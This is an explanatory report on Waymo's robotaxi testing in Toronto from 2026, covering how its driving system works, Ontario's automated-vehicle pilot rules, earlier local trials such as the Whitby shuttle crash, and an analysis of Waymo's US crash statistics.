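# Waymo's Arrival on Toronto Streets and the Concerns About Its Safety

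## What Waymo is and how its cars drive

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began putting cars on Toronto streets in the autumn of 2026. By 3 November, residents were spotting them and raising safety concerns, according to MobileSyrup's *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (2026). The cars had people at the wheel and carried no paying passengers. Waymo (2026) announced on 16 October that it aims to carry its first Toronto riders in 2028.

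Elsewhere, Waymo sells rides in robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves with nobody in the driver's seat. Customers hail them through an app. The business started in 2009 as a research project inside Google and became a separate company in 2016. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020 (Sagan, 2020, *Waymo launches ‘fully driverless’ rides*).

Alphabet still owns Waymo but no longer pays for it alone. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) describes the US$16 billion funding round that set this valuation in February 2026, and Waymo's first loan, of US$5 billion, in October. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests Canadians' public pension contributions, is also a long-term investor. It is hard to tell from outside how much money Waymo itself loses, because Alphabet reports it as part of a division called Other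 Bets, which lost US$2.05 billion on revenue of US$372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

At the end of October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, by Hong's count. It had about 4,000 cars, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. In October, *Waymo eyes Toronto launch in 2028. Here's what to know* (Casaletto, 2026) gave the usual figure of more than 500,000 paid trips a week. That figure is a minimum and is probably out of date, since The Peak's *Waymo plots its Canadian expansion* used it when Waymo served only 11 cities. In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The lifetime total of 20 million trips in the Toronto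 coverage is even older. Waymo announced it in February, when it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, and at that pace it would have added about 14 million more by October.

Waymo has published different figures for the distance its cars have driven without a human driver. Its Toronto page gives over 450 million kilometres, while the October announcement, and the press reports that followed it, gave over 400 million. Both can be true, since both are minimums and probably come from different dates. In September Waymo published a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, covering 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) up to the end of June 2026. The October announcement used the 400 million figure when citing the same comparison, so the lower number looks like the June total rounded down.

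The fleet has since added about 50 million miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate it would have passed 450 million kilometres in July. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the total was above 300 million miles, or about 483 million kilometres, by 29 October. That is the best current figure, and none of the distance was driven in Toronto. Casaletto's weekly distance of more than four million kilometres does not fit these figures. Fifty million miles a quarter is nearly four million miles a week, so the weekly figure was probably in miles and never converted.

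### How the system makes a left turn

Waymo calls its automated driving system the Waymo Driver. It consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, brake, accelerate and watch the road in place of a person. A left turn shows most of what the system has to do. Suppose a robotaxi heading west on College Street has to turn left into a side street. Streetcar tracks run down the middle of College and bike lanes run along its edges, so the car has to cross the oncoming track, the oncoming traffic and then the far bike lane, where a cyclist is riding towards it.

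Long before the trip, people drive sensor-equipped cars through the city, and Waymo uses the recordings to build a detailed three-dimensional map of the streets. The map includes lanes, curbs, crosswalks, stop lines, signs, and which traffic light governs which lane. For the College Street turn, it would include the position of the rails, the edge of the bike lane and any rush-hour ban on left turns at that corner. The first job of the cars now in Toronto is to make this map. A crew digging up the tracks can make the map out of date overnight, so the software has to check it against the street as it is.

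A Waymo car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras pick up colour and writing, so the car uses them to identify traffic lights, signs and streetcar turn signals. Radar sends out radio waves and measures speed directly from the change in the returning wave, and it works well in rain and darkness. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that bounces off a cyclist 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds, and many such pulses give the rider's shape and exact position. According to Waymo's Toronto page, the sensors together cover the full circle around the car out to 300 metres, but that figure doesn't establish how well they work in snow.

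This turn is hard because an oncoming streetcar stopped at the corner may hide the cyclist. The car's lasers, cameras and radar cannot be relied on to detect a rider behind a streetcar, whatever their range. The software has to allow for a person it has not detected, as a careful human driver does.

Next, the system needs to place the car on the map. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres, especially among tall buildings, which is enough to leave a waiting car on the oncoming track instead of beside it. So the software matches features the sensors detect, such as curbs, poles and building fronts, to the same features on the map. This narrows the car's position to within centimetres.

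Software trained by Waymo then predicts what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will do. A useful prediction includes several possibilities and how likely each one is. The cyclist will most likely ride straight on, but she may also brake, swing out around a parked van, or turn into the same side street. The software continually revises these estimates as her speed and position change.

Finally, the system chooses a path and a speed. As an illustration, suppose the car starts from a standstill, must travel 15 metres before its rear bumper clears the bike lane, and accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared. The crossing takes √(2 × 15 ÷ 1.5) seconds, or about 4.5. A cyclist 30 metres away at 20 kilometres an hour arrives in 5.4 seconds, less than a second after the car clears the lane. On an electric bike at 30 kilometres an hour, she would arrive in 3.6 seconds and hit the side of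 the car. The car should wait in either case, and an error of a few kilometres an hour in estimating her speed could cause a collision when the gap is this tight.

When the software finds no path that it rates as safe, the car stops by default, preferably out of the way of traffic. On College Street, a car that stops halfway through the turn may be on the rails, and a streetcar cannot steer around it. Stopping protects the cyclist from being hit by a moving car, but it can also strand a streetcar full of people or block an ambulance.

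If the software can't determine how to proceed and there is no immediate danger, the car can request remote assistance from staff elsewhere. For example, if a work crew has put cones across half of the side street, a staff member looks at the camera images and either confirms that the street is open or suggests another route. The software on board continues to steer and brake. Remote assistance can get a stuck car moving again, but the images take time to arrive and a person needs time to understand them, so the cyclist depends on the software alone if a turn goes wrong.

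### What "Level 4" means

Engineers classify such systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At Level 0, a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time; many new cars have such a system. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no human help within set limits of place and conditions, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. A Level 5 car would do the same without those limits, anywhere a person could drive.

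Waymo's system is Level 4. The makers of a Level 4 system intend it to drive only in certain places, at certain speeds and in certain weather, so a good record within those limits is weak evidence of how it would perform on other streets or in other weather. The level describes what the system can do when it is switched on, but a person may be driving the car on a given day. While a person is steering, a Waymo car is effectively an ordinary car.

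### The four stages before and after launch

Waymo introduces its cars to a new city in four stages rather than offering rides to customers immediately. The danger to other people on the street changes with each stage.

The first is manual driving, in which a person drives while the sensors record the streets. The software does not control the car, so its mistakes cannot hurt anyone, and the car adds about as much risk as any other car with a professional driver.

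In supervised testing, the automated system drives while a trained person, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist, sits in the driver's seat ready to take over. At this stage a software error can affect how the car moves on the street, and the protection against it is that person's attention. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the supervisor of a system that is nearly always right rarely has to act, and may then have only a second to do so. Tech Newsday's *Waymo eyes Canada as next market for robotaxi expansion* describes the best-known failure, in which a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. American crash investigators found that the safety driver at the wheel had been looking at her phone. Uber's system was an early one, but the failure was partly due to relying on a human supervisor, a risk that every company testing this way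 has to guard against.

In driverless testing, the system drives with nobody in the driver's seat, but not yet as an ordinary paid service. Miami reached this stage in November 2025, and Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow within weeks, all before the service opened to riders in 2026. Before deployment, the company puts its system through a formal safety review against acceptance criteria that it has published. No one in the car can correct a bad turn during these tests, and the people at risk are mostly those outside it, who have not chosen to take part.

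A paid service carries passengers and uses more cars than testing does. The cars pull over all day to pick people up and let them out, often beside a bike lane, where an opening door can knock down a cyclist. They also share the same basic software, so a fault that occurs once in a million turns may hardly appear in a test fleet but recur regularly among thousands of taxis. A correction can also reach the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers.

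San Diego gives an idea of the pace. Waymo tried its system there earlier in 2025, and by November it was seeking wider permits and training the city's first responders (Waymo, 2025). It took its first riders in 2026 and opened to everyone on 14 October 2026. Progress can also reverse. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended paid freeway rides in every market that had them, as CityNews' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported. Waymo continued freeway testing with specialists at the wheel, which put it back from the fourth stage to the second on freeways.

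In early November 2026, Toronto was at the first stage, possibly close to the second. Waymo promised manual driving within days, with mapping and supervised testing to follow, but gave no date for the move to supervised testing. Press accounts differ on when testing would start. Reynolds (2026), in *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles*, reported that both mapping and test runs would start that fall, whereas McGrath (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?*, put the first test drives in 2027. According to Casaletto, the provincial approval covers both manual driving and testing. Both stages have a person in the driver's seat, so a pedestrian would struggle to tell them apart.

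It is also uncertain when Waymo's cars in Toronto will stop having human drivers. Nichols (2026) wrote in *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto* that they would have them until 2028, but 2028 is the target for the first riders. If Waymo follows the approach it took in Miami, and the province allows it, the cars will run with no one in the driver's seat for some time before they carry customers.

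## 2016 to 2025: Ontario's testing rules and the first trials around Toronto

Ontario bars self-driving vehicles from public roads unless their owner has the province's approval to test them. The rule comes from the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 306/15* (2015), which took effect on 1 January 2016 and set up the Automated Vehicle Pilot Program. Waymo joined the program in October 2026. The City of Toronto's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto Under the Highway Traffic Act* (2025) reports 14 approved participants up to April 2025. The best-documented trials involved two shuttle buses, a three-wheeled delivery vehicle and a fleet of grocery trucks. None closely resembled a robotaxi service, but they give some idea of how the rules work in practice.

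### Testing with a person in the driver's seat

The regulation covers motor vehicles and streetcars with Level 3, 4 or 5 automated driving systems, whether or not the system is switched on. Waymo therefore needed approval even for manual driving, and it must report any collision that happens at that stage.

Only the company that built an automated vehicle, or converted an ordinary one, may apply to test it, and the company must own the vehicle. A taxi firm, for example, could not buy self-driving cars and test them itself. A company that converts vehicles must also satisfy the Registrar of Motor Vehicles, a provincial official, that it has the necessary expertise.

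Under these rules, the Registrar can demand any relevant information, ask for a demonstration that the vehicle is safe to drive in Ontario, attach any condition to an approval, or refuse approval. The Registrar can also revoke an approval if the company gave false information, broke a condition or tested unsafely. Revocation takes effect when the notice arrives, or on the next business day if the notice comes by email.

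This makes the program hard to judge from the regulation alone. The regulation sets no special speed limit for test vehicles, no weather restrictions and no cap on fleet size. The Registrar could limit a company to two slow vehicles on quiet streets or approve hundreds of cars. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Guide* (2023) asks applicants to allow 5 to 10 business days for a reply. That isn't long to assess a complicated driving system, although some reviews probably take longer.

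Throughout a test, the driver must stay in the driver's seat and monitor the vehicle. The law treats this person as the driver even while the software is steering. If a Waymo car ran a red light during supervised testing, the specialist in the seat could presumably get the ticket. The car needs a switch within easy reach that turns the system on and off, and an alarm that sounds if the system fails. After an alarm, either the driver must take over or the car must move out of traffic and stop.

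These rules rely heavily on the driver paying attention, which is the weak point of supervised testing. The regulation does not limit how long someone may supervise without a break or require a camera to check that they are watching the road, though the Registrar could impose either requirement as a condition.

The owner must carry at least $5 million in liability insurance, or $8 million for a vehicle with eight or more passenger seats. The owner has 10 days to report a collision to the Registrar, including the location, the people involved, the apparent cause and any injuries or damage. The regulation requires broader reports on testing only when the Minister of Transportation asks for them, but the ministry requires an annual report as a condition of participation. Ministry staff also speak with each participant every six months.

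### Testing with nobody in the driver's seat

For the first three years, every test vehicle needed a driver. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 517/18* (2018) dropped that requirement for Level 4 and 5 vehicles from 1 January 2019. It also wrote the insurance minimums into the regulation and removed factory-built Level 3 cars from the program so that ordinary owners could drive them.

A company that already tests with drivers must file a new application before it removes them. The Government of Ontario's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, the ministry's page for applicants, lists the extra conditions. The company must declare, based on earlier testing, that its technology is safe and effective, and the ministry may ask for proof. The company must also state the places, speeds and weather in which the system is designed to drive.

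Someone must be able to monitor the vehicle and control it if necessary, and the company must explain how it would bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The ministry's page does not define "control", so it is unclear whether Waymo's remote assistance staff, who do not steer the car, would meet the requirement.

Other conditions are meant to help people outside the vehicle. The company must give police, municipalities and other affected authorities a plan for how the vehicle will behave around emergency crews and construction zones. It must tell the municipality where it will test but doesn't need the municipality's consent. The vehicle must carry signs at the front and back showing that it drives itself.

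The safety declaration looks like the weakest of these protections. The ministry sets no minimum distance or period of supervised testing before a company can make the declaration, and the company is the first to assess its own system. How well the declaration works depends largely on whether officials ask for the proof and what they do with it.

The company must also accept full liability. The ministry lists this only among the conditions for driverless testing, though some commentary applies it to the whole program. The confusion may come from an older version of the page, the Government of Ontario's *Ontario’s Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, where the ministry wrote more broadly that pilot applicants accept liability for at-fault collisions caused by the technology.

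Waymo's cars in Toronto now have people at the wheel, so if a car injured a cyclist, the ordinary law on drivers, owners and insurance would apply. The cyclist could not count on a promise from Waymo to accept full liability unless the Registrar had made that a condition of Waymo's approval. For a vehicle with no driver, the regulation itself lets an injured person recover losses from the owner, reduced by the injured person's own share of the fault.

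### The Whitby shuttle crash

The only known serious injury in these trials happened in Whitby, a town in Durham Region, east of Toronto. In 2021 the region's transit agency began running an automated electric shuttle on a six-kilometre loop from the local commuter rail station. A safety attendant on board could stop the shuttle or take over the driving. Over four months, the shuttle carried more than 250 people and covered 2,390 kilometres in automated and manual mode combined, according to Durham Region Transit (2022).

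The vehicle was an Olli 2.0, made by the American company Local Motors. Toronto was testing the same model in West Rouge, a neighbourhood in Scarborough. The City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Case Study* (2022) gives its top speed as 20 kilometres an hour in automated mode and 40 when a person was driving.

At about 3:50 p.m. on 16 December 2021, the Whitby shuttle was heading south on Watson Street West when it went out of control, veered across the oncoming lane, left the road and hit a tree. The 23-year-old attendant, who was alone on board, suffered life-threatening injuries. That evening, CP24's *1 person critically injured in Whitby collision involving self-driving shuttle* (2021) reported that the cause was unknown.

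Police later found that the shuttle had been in manual mode before and during the crash, according to Global News' *Autonomous bus was in manual mode when it crashed in Whitby*. The systems meant to prevent collisions worked only in automated mode, so they were off. The police statement, reproduced in Today's Northumberland's *Durham Police*, does not explain why the shuttle went out of control. An error by the attendant, a mechanical fault or something on the road could have caused it, and police were still investigating. By then the attendant had left hospital, and police expected a full recovery.

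The crash shows that a test vehicle can be less safe than an ordinary one while a person is driving it, but it is not evidence that the driving software failed. In manual mode, the attendant's shuttle could go twice as fast as in automated mode, without the protection it had in that mode. Waymo also began with manual driving in Toronto, but its vehicles are road cars fitted with extra equipment and the Olli was a purpose-built, low-speed shuttle, so the comparison is loose.

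Durham Region suspended the service the day after the crash, pending an investigation, according to Connect Whitby's *Whitby Autonomous Vehicle Electric Shuttle Project*. On 2 February 2022 it announced the end of the project. Electric Autonomy's *What autonomous shuttle setbacks in Whitby and Toronto tell us about safety* (2022) reports that Local Motors had gone out of business in January and could no longer maintain the shuttle. Toronto had also suspended its trial after the crash, and then cancelled it. The transit agency said the crash had nothing to do with the company's closure. Because the crash and the closure happened within weeks of each other, it is hard to know whether either project would have survived the crash alone.

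The West Rouge shuttle never carried the public. After 30 days of mapping and checks, it started road tests in October 2021 on a four-kilometre route to the Rouge Hill commuter station, always with an attendant on board. In automated mode it travelled at no more than 20 kilometres an hour on streets with limits of 40 to 50. City staff also recorded worrying faults, which were later confused with those of a different vehicle.

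### Magna's delivery vehicles

Magna International, a car-parts manufacturer based in Aurora, Ontario, tested the Last Mile Delivery Device, a three-wheeled vehicle that carried food and small packages in locked compartments with nobody aboard. It was 1.8 metres long and nearly as tall as a car. It weighed 700 pounds (about 320 kilograms), according to a letter to city councillors by Grush (2025), the director of the non-profit Urban Robotics Foundation.

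The vehicle in Magna's trial drove at no more than 32 kilometres an hour, kept to streets with speed limits of 40 or less, and never turned left. A car followed it with a driver and a supervisor, who could trigger an emergency stop and push the vehicle to the side of the road. A third person, working elsewhere in Toronto, watched through its cameras and could take full control. Magna planned to pause the trial in heavy rain, in moderate or heavy snow, and whenever snow hid the road markings.

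The province approved two vehicles. Magna began running them on the road on 26 May 2025, according to the City of Toronto's *Supplementary Report on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto* (2025). Magna hoped to expand to 20, but it needed provincial approval each time it added more.

City staff reviewed the application at the ministry's invitation and noticed that Magna answered many of their safety questions by pointing to the human supervisors. That was a sensible way to run a trial, but it meant the results would provide little evidence of how the vehicle would behave alone. Grush supported such trials but saw problems with the car following the delivery vehicle. It added traffic, could lose the delivery vehicle at a light, and put the supervisor in danger whenever they had to step into the street. He also worried that a driver turning left might not see such a small vehicle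 coming through an intersection behind a truck.

In October 2025 Ashley Curtis, the acting head of the city's transportation department, sent the province a list of faults in automated vehicles. Curtis combined faults from two trials, Magna's and the West Rouge shuttle, without saying which vehicle had which fault. The list included frequent abrupt stops, an inability to turn right on a red light, trouble taking turns at stop signs, veering out of the lane, broken turn signals, and a shutdown and restart in live traffic. The letter, Curtis (2024), *Comments from the City of Toronto (COT) on the Proposed Extension*, has the wrong year, since it discusses the 2025 trial.

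Jennifer Niece, a manager in the same department, said in Global News' *Magna’s automated vehicles faced construction and red light issues* that the lane veering, the broken signals and the shutdown all involved the 2021 shuttle. Members of the public had reported Magna's vehicle for not turning right on a red light and for hesitating too long at stop signs and around construction signs. Niece called the number of reports very small. City staff had seen the vehicles only in storage, because nobody had invited them to watch the vehicles drive.

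She did not say which vehicle had stopped abruptly, so the public record doesn't show whether Magna's did. The faults people reported in Magna's vehicle were mostly a nuisance. Waiting for a green light before turning right is legal, though it may frustrate the drivers behind. The shuttle's faults were more dangerous, especially a shutdown in a live lane when it could not pull over.

A provincial official told Global News that the ministry had received no reports of collisions, traffic incidents or safety violations in the trial. Toronto police had received no calls about self-driving vehicles. This is mildly reassuring at best. If each of the two vehicles had driven 50 kilometres every day for five months, they would have covered about 15,000 kilometres together. Plenty of people drive that far in a year without a crash, and each trial vehicle had three people watching over it.

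Relations between the city and the province were poor by the end of the trial. On 26 June 2025 city council told staff to send the premier and the transportation minister its objection to the trial. Neither office replied, according to the City of Toronto's *Correspondence Update on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* (2025). Curtis complained that the ministry had declined to send anyone to two committee meetings about the trial. Magna ended the trial in the fall of 2025, and the city clerk gave no reason. There is no sign that the province revoked the approval, or that the reported faults were the reason the trial ended.

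### Gatik's trucks and the rules for commercial vehicles

Gatik, a California company, ran a much larger trial. Between January 2020 and October 2022, it made more than 150,000 automated deliveries for the supermarket company Loblaw in Peel Region, west of Toronto, according to the City of Toronto. City staff called the service driverless, but it always had a safety driver on board. They mentioned no crashes, but they compiled their short account from company websites and news coverage, so it is weak evidence that there were none.

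In 2025 Gatik began rolling out 50 automated box trucks for Loblaw in Toronto. CP24's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026) places these trucks under the same provincial program as Waymo's cars. That may be wrong, because Ontario created a separate program for commercial vehicles on 1 August 2025. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Commercial Motor Vehicle Pilot Program* explains that the older program was for passenger vehicles, light delivery trucks and vans, and small shuttles. The new one covers specified types of truck, from some two-axle trucks up to tractor-trailers. A box truck could fit either program, and it is unclear which one covers Gatik's.

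The newer rules are considerably stricter. They come from the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 161/25* (2025) and the detailed program conditions published alongside it.

| | Pilot program that covers Waymo | Commercial vehicle program |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum liability insurance | $5 million, or $8 million with eight or more passenger seats | $10 million |
| Deadline for reporting a collision | 10 days | 24 hours |
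| Vehicle blocks traffic without a collision | No general duty to report it promptly | Report within 24 hours, and tell the municipality if it happened on a municipal road |
| Collision in automated mode | No general duty to stop using the vehicle | Vehicle stays out of service until the ministry allows it back |
| Before driverless testing | Company declares its technology safe; no set minimum of testing | 100,000 km of supervised testing in North America and two years of it in Ontario |
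| Regular reports | Annual | Monthly trip records and an annual report |
| End date | 13 October 2027 | 1 August 2035 |

A loaded tractor-trailer can do far more damage than a car, which justifies some of the difference. But several of the truck rules address problems that a robotaxi can cause just as easily. If a Waymo car stopped on the streetcar tracks and held up a full streetcar for 20 minutes, the general rules for cars would not require Waymo to tell the Registrar or the city that week, because there was no collision. If a truck did the same on a city street, its operator would have to notify both the ministry and the city within a day.

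The truck program also requires companies to show first that they can operate safely in lower-risk conditions. The ministry may bar their trucks from transit routes, school zones and streets crowded with pedestrians and cyclists, and from driving in darkness or bad weather. The general rules for cars don't require companies to start in lower-risk conditions, so a company could begin supervised testing on a downtown streetcar route at rush hour unless the Registrar's conditions prevented it.

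The distance requirement would hardly affect Waymo, which has already driven far more than 100,000 kilometres in North America. The two-year minimum would matter more. If Waymo had to complete two years of supervised testing in Ontario and began in late 2026, it could not test without a driver until late 2028, the year it wants to be carrying passengers.

### The rules now in force and what the public can see

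The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 268/25* (2025), filed on 27 November 2025, extended O. Reg. 306/15 from 1 January 2026 to 13 October 2027. Older copies of O. Reg. 306/15 still show the earlier end date. Without the extension, the program would have ended before Waymo joined it in October 2026. The 2027 end date still applied when Waymo received its approval, according to EconoTimes' *Ontario Clears Waymo for Toronto Robotaxi Testing Ahead of 2028 Goal* (2026).

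The amendment changed nothing else. The ministry had proposed wider changes in 2021, including rules for small utility robots, but decided on 8 August 2025 not to proceed, as recorded in the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021). Waymo is therefore testing under essentially the 2019 rules. Under the extension, the minister still had to evaluate the program before 1 January 2026, more than 21 months before the testing is now due to end.

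The city had asked for more when the province proposed the extension. Curtis wanted strict limits on the number of vehicles until a company had shown it could obey the basic rules of the road. In the letter, Curtis also asked for direct human oversight until a vehicle could deal with crossing guards and people directing traffic, and for a clear answer on who should face charges when a driverless vehicle is at fault. The amendment included none of these requests, though the Registrar could still apply some of them to individual companies.

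Residents would have trouble finding out whether that has happened. At the ministry's request, the city kept Magna's approval letter and related correspondence confidential, even though councillors had asked about the conditions. The city did publish Magna's main operating limits in its own report. If the province handles Waymo's approval the same way, people in Toronto may not learn which streets, hours or weather it covers unless Waymo or an official tells them.

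Ontario also collects information on collisions and takeovers, but the regulation doesn't require the ministry to publish any of it. Municipalities don't receive the annual reports either. City staff had to compile their own list of earlier trials from news stories and company websites, so Curtis asked the province to publish a list of approved trials and a summary of any traffic incidents. Most of what the public learned about the Whitby crash came from the police and the transit agency.

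Takeover figures would be useful in Toronto once supervised testing begins, because there may be few collisions to count. The ministry calls a takeover a disengagement, and its annual form covers unplanned ones, whether the system or the driver initiated them. The form also includes the distance driven, so readers can calculate the number of unplanned takeovers per 1,000 kilometres.

A falling takeover rate could mean that the software had improved, or just that the company had moved its cars from streets like Spadina Avenue to quiet suburbs, where driving is easier. The rate also depends on the specialist, because a cautious one takes over more often than a relaxed one. Publishing the reasons for takeovers and their locations would help people interpret the rate. The ministry already asks companies for the causes of collisions and the conditions in which they test, so it has at least some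 of this information.

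## 2020 to 2026: what the American crash figures show

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the American cities where researchers have compared the two. Most of the evidence is recent. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that the cars drove about 74,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in 2020. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, more than four fifths of them after 2024.

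Waymo excludes manual driving and supervised testing from its comparison. The figures therefore help in judging the taxi service planned for 2028, but they are a poor guide to the cars now on Toronto streets, which have people at the wheel.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo publishes its results on a web page called Safety Impact. It starts with the crash reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. These must include every crash in which an airbag went off or someone was allegedly injured. Waymo counts the crashes in which its driverless car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, but leaves out those in which its car was legally parked.

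The human benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance on comparable roads. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where its cars run, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because people crash more often per mile in dense areas.

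The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than collisions, so a collision between two human drivers counts as two. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human collisions would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises its count of human drivers' crashes for its broadest injury measure, presumably by dividing by 0.68, which turns 68 reported crashes into 100. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, for which it has no good estimate of how many go unreported.

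The comparison itself is simple:

reduction = 1 − (observed crashes ÷ expected crashes)

For crashes with any reported injury, the human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 1,023 over the 271.3 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number would drop to about 696 and the reduction to 74%.

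### The figures to June 2026

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer both for crashes with any injury and for crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The reduction varies widely by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
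| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Fewer crashes at intersections account for nearly half of the total reduction. Rear-end crashes show the least improvement, as a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind. They make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

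Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper by the same group, on 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. The Safety Impact page applies the same method to newer data, so reviewers have checked the method but not the latest numbers.

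The serious-injury figure has risen slightly with each update. It was 92% for the 170.7 million miles to December 2025, and Waymo (2026) gave 94% for the 220 million miles to March 2026. The updates are cumulative and mostly cover the same crashes, so the rise is weak evidence that the software is improving. All three percentages are consistent with a count of three serious crashes, which suggests that Waymo recorded no new ones in the first half of 2026.

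The count of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as unknown until it has the police report, and classes it as serious only if the report describes an incapacitating injury or a death. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 90%.

### What two or three crashes can prove

John Lorinc, a Toronto journalist who writes about cities, quoted an earlier version of these figures in his column for the magazine Spacing, *Waymo aims to get a driverless foot in Toronto’s door*. He gave a 91% reduction in serious crashes, or 20 fewer, from data up to June 2025. If 20 is 91% of the expected total, that total is about 22 (20 ÷ 0.91), so Waymo must have had two.

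A percentage based on only two crashes is very uncertain, because crashes come irregularly and a fleet that averages five over some distance will occasionally have two. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual statistical model for such counts, the long-run averages that could plausibly produce two crashes range from about 0.24 to 7.2, at 95% confidence. Compared with the 22 crashes expected, that is a reduction of between 67% and 99%.

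The data to June 2025 showed with reasonable confidence that Waymo's cars were safer than the human benchmark, but did not show whether the cars prevented two thirds of serious crashes or nearly all of them.

The same calculation on the newer data, with three observed crashes and about 58 expected, gives a narrower range of 85% to 99%. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calculation treats an inexact benchmark as exact. The serious-injury figures for individual cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over the same distance, and about one time in seven they would have none.

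The count of all injury crashes becomes useful much sooner. In Atlanta, Waymo had about seven injury crashes when 56 were expected, a difference unlikely to be due to luck. Toronto would probably also need several million miles for a meaningful injury figure and tens of millions for a meaningful serious-injury figure.

### Deaths

The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, mistakenly reported that Waymo claims to reduce fatal crashes by 92%. Waymo's figure was for crashes that cause "serious or fatal injuries", most of which kill nobody. The company has not published a separate figure for deaths, saying it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful.

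A rough calculation supports this. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, or three to four deaths over 271.3 million miles. If three deaths were expected, there would be none about 5% of the time, so even a record of no deaths would be only moderately strong evidence.

The national rate includes rural highways and freeways, so it is a poor match for robotaxis in cities. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Excluding freeways, human drivers in the areas they studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

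Waymo's serious-injury count includes deaths, so it has had at most three fatal crashes, unless one of the crashes still marked unknown was fatal. If it has had none, its fatal-crash rate is very probably lower than that of human drivers, by at least 38% at the usual confidence level. If it has had three, the data are compatible with no reduction. Waymo drives 50 million miles a quarter, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash, so this won't be settled quickly.

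Waymo has also tried to answer the question by simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced one of the human drivers with the Waymo Driver. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but a simulation can only test the dangers its designers include.

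### Studies from outside the company

Waymo produces much of the research on its own safety and has an obvious interest in the results. The study by Teoh and colleagues best addresses that concern, because they work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, and they did not use Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

Three researchers started with 977 separate incidents that self-driving companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%), including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver.

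Over about 50 million miles, Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68%, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

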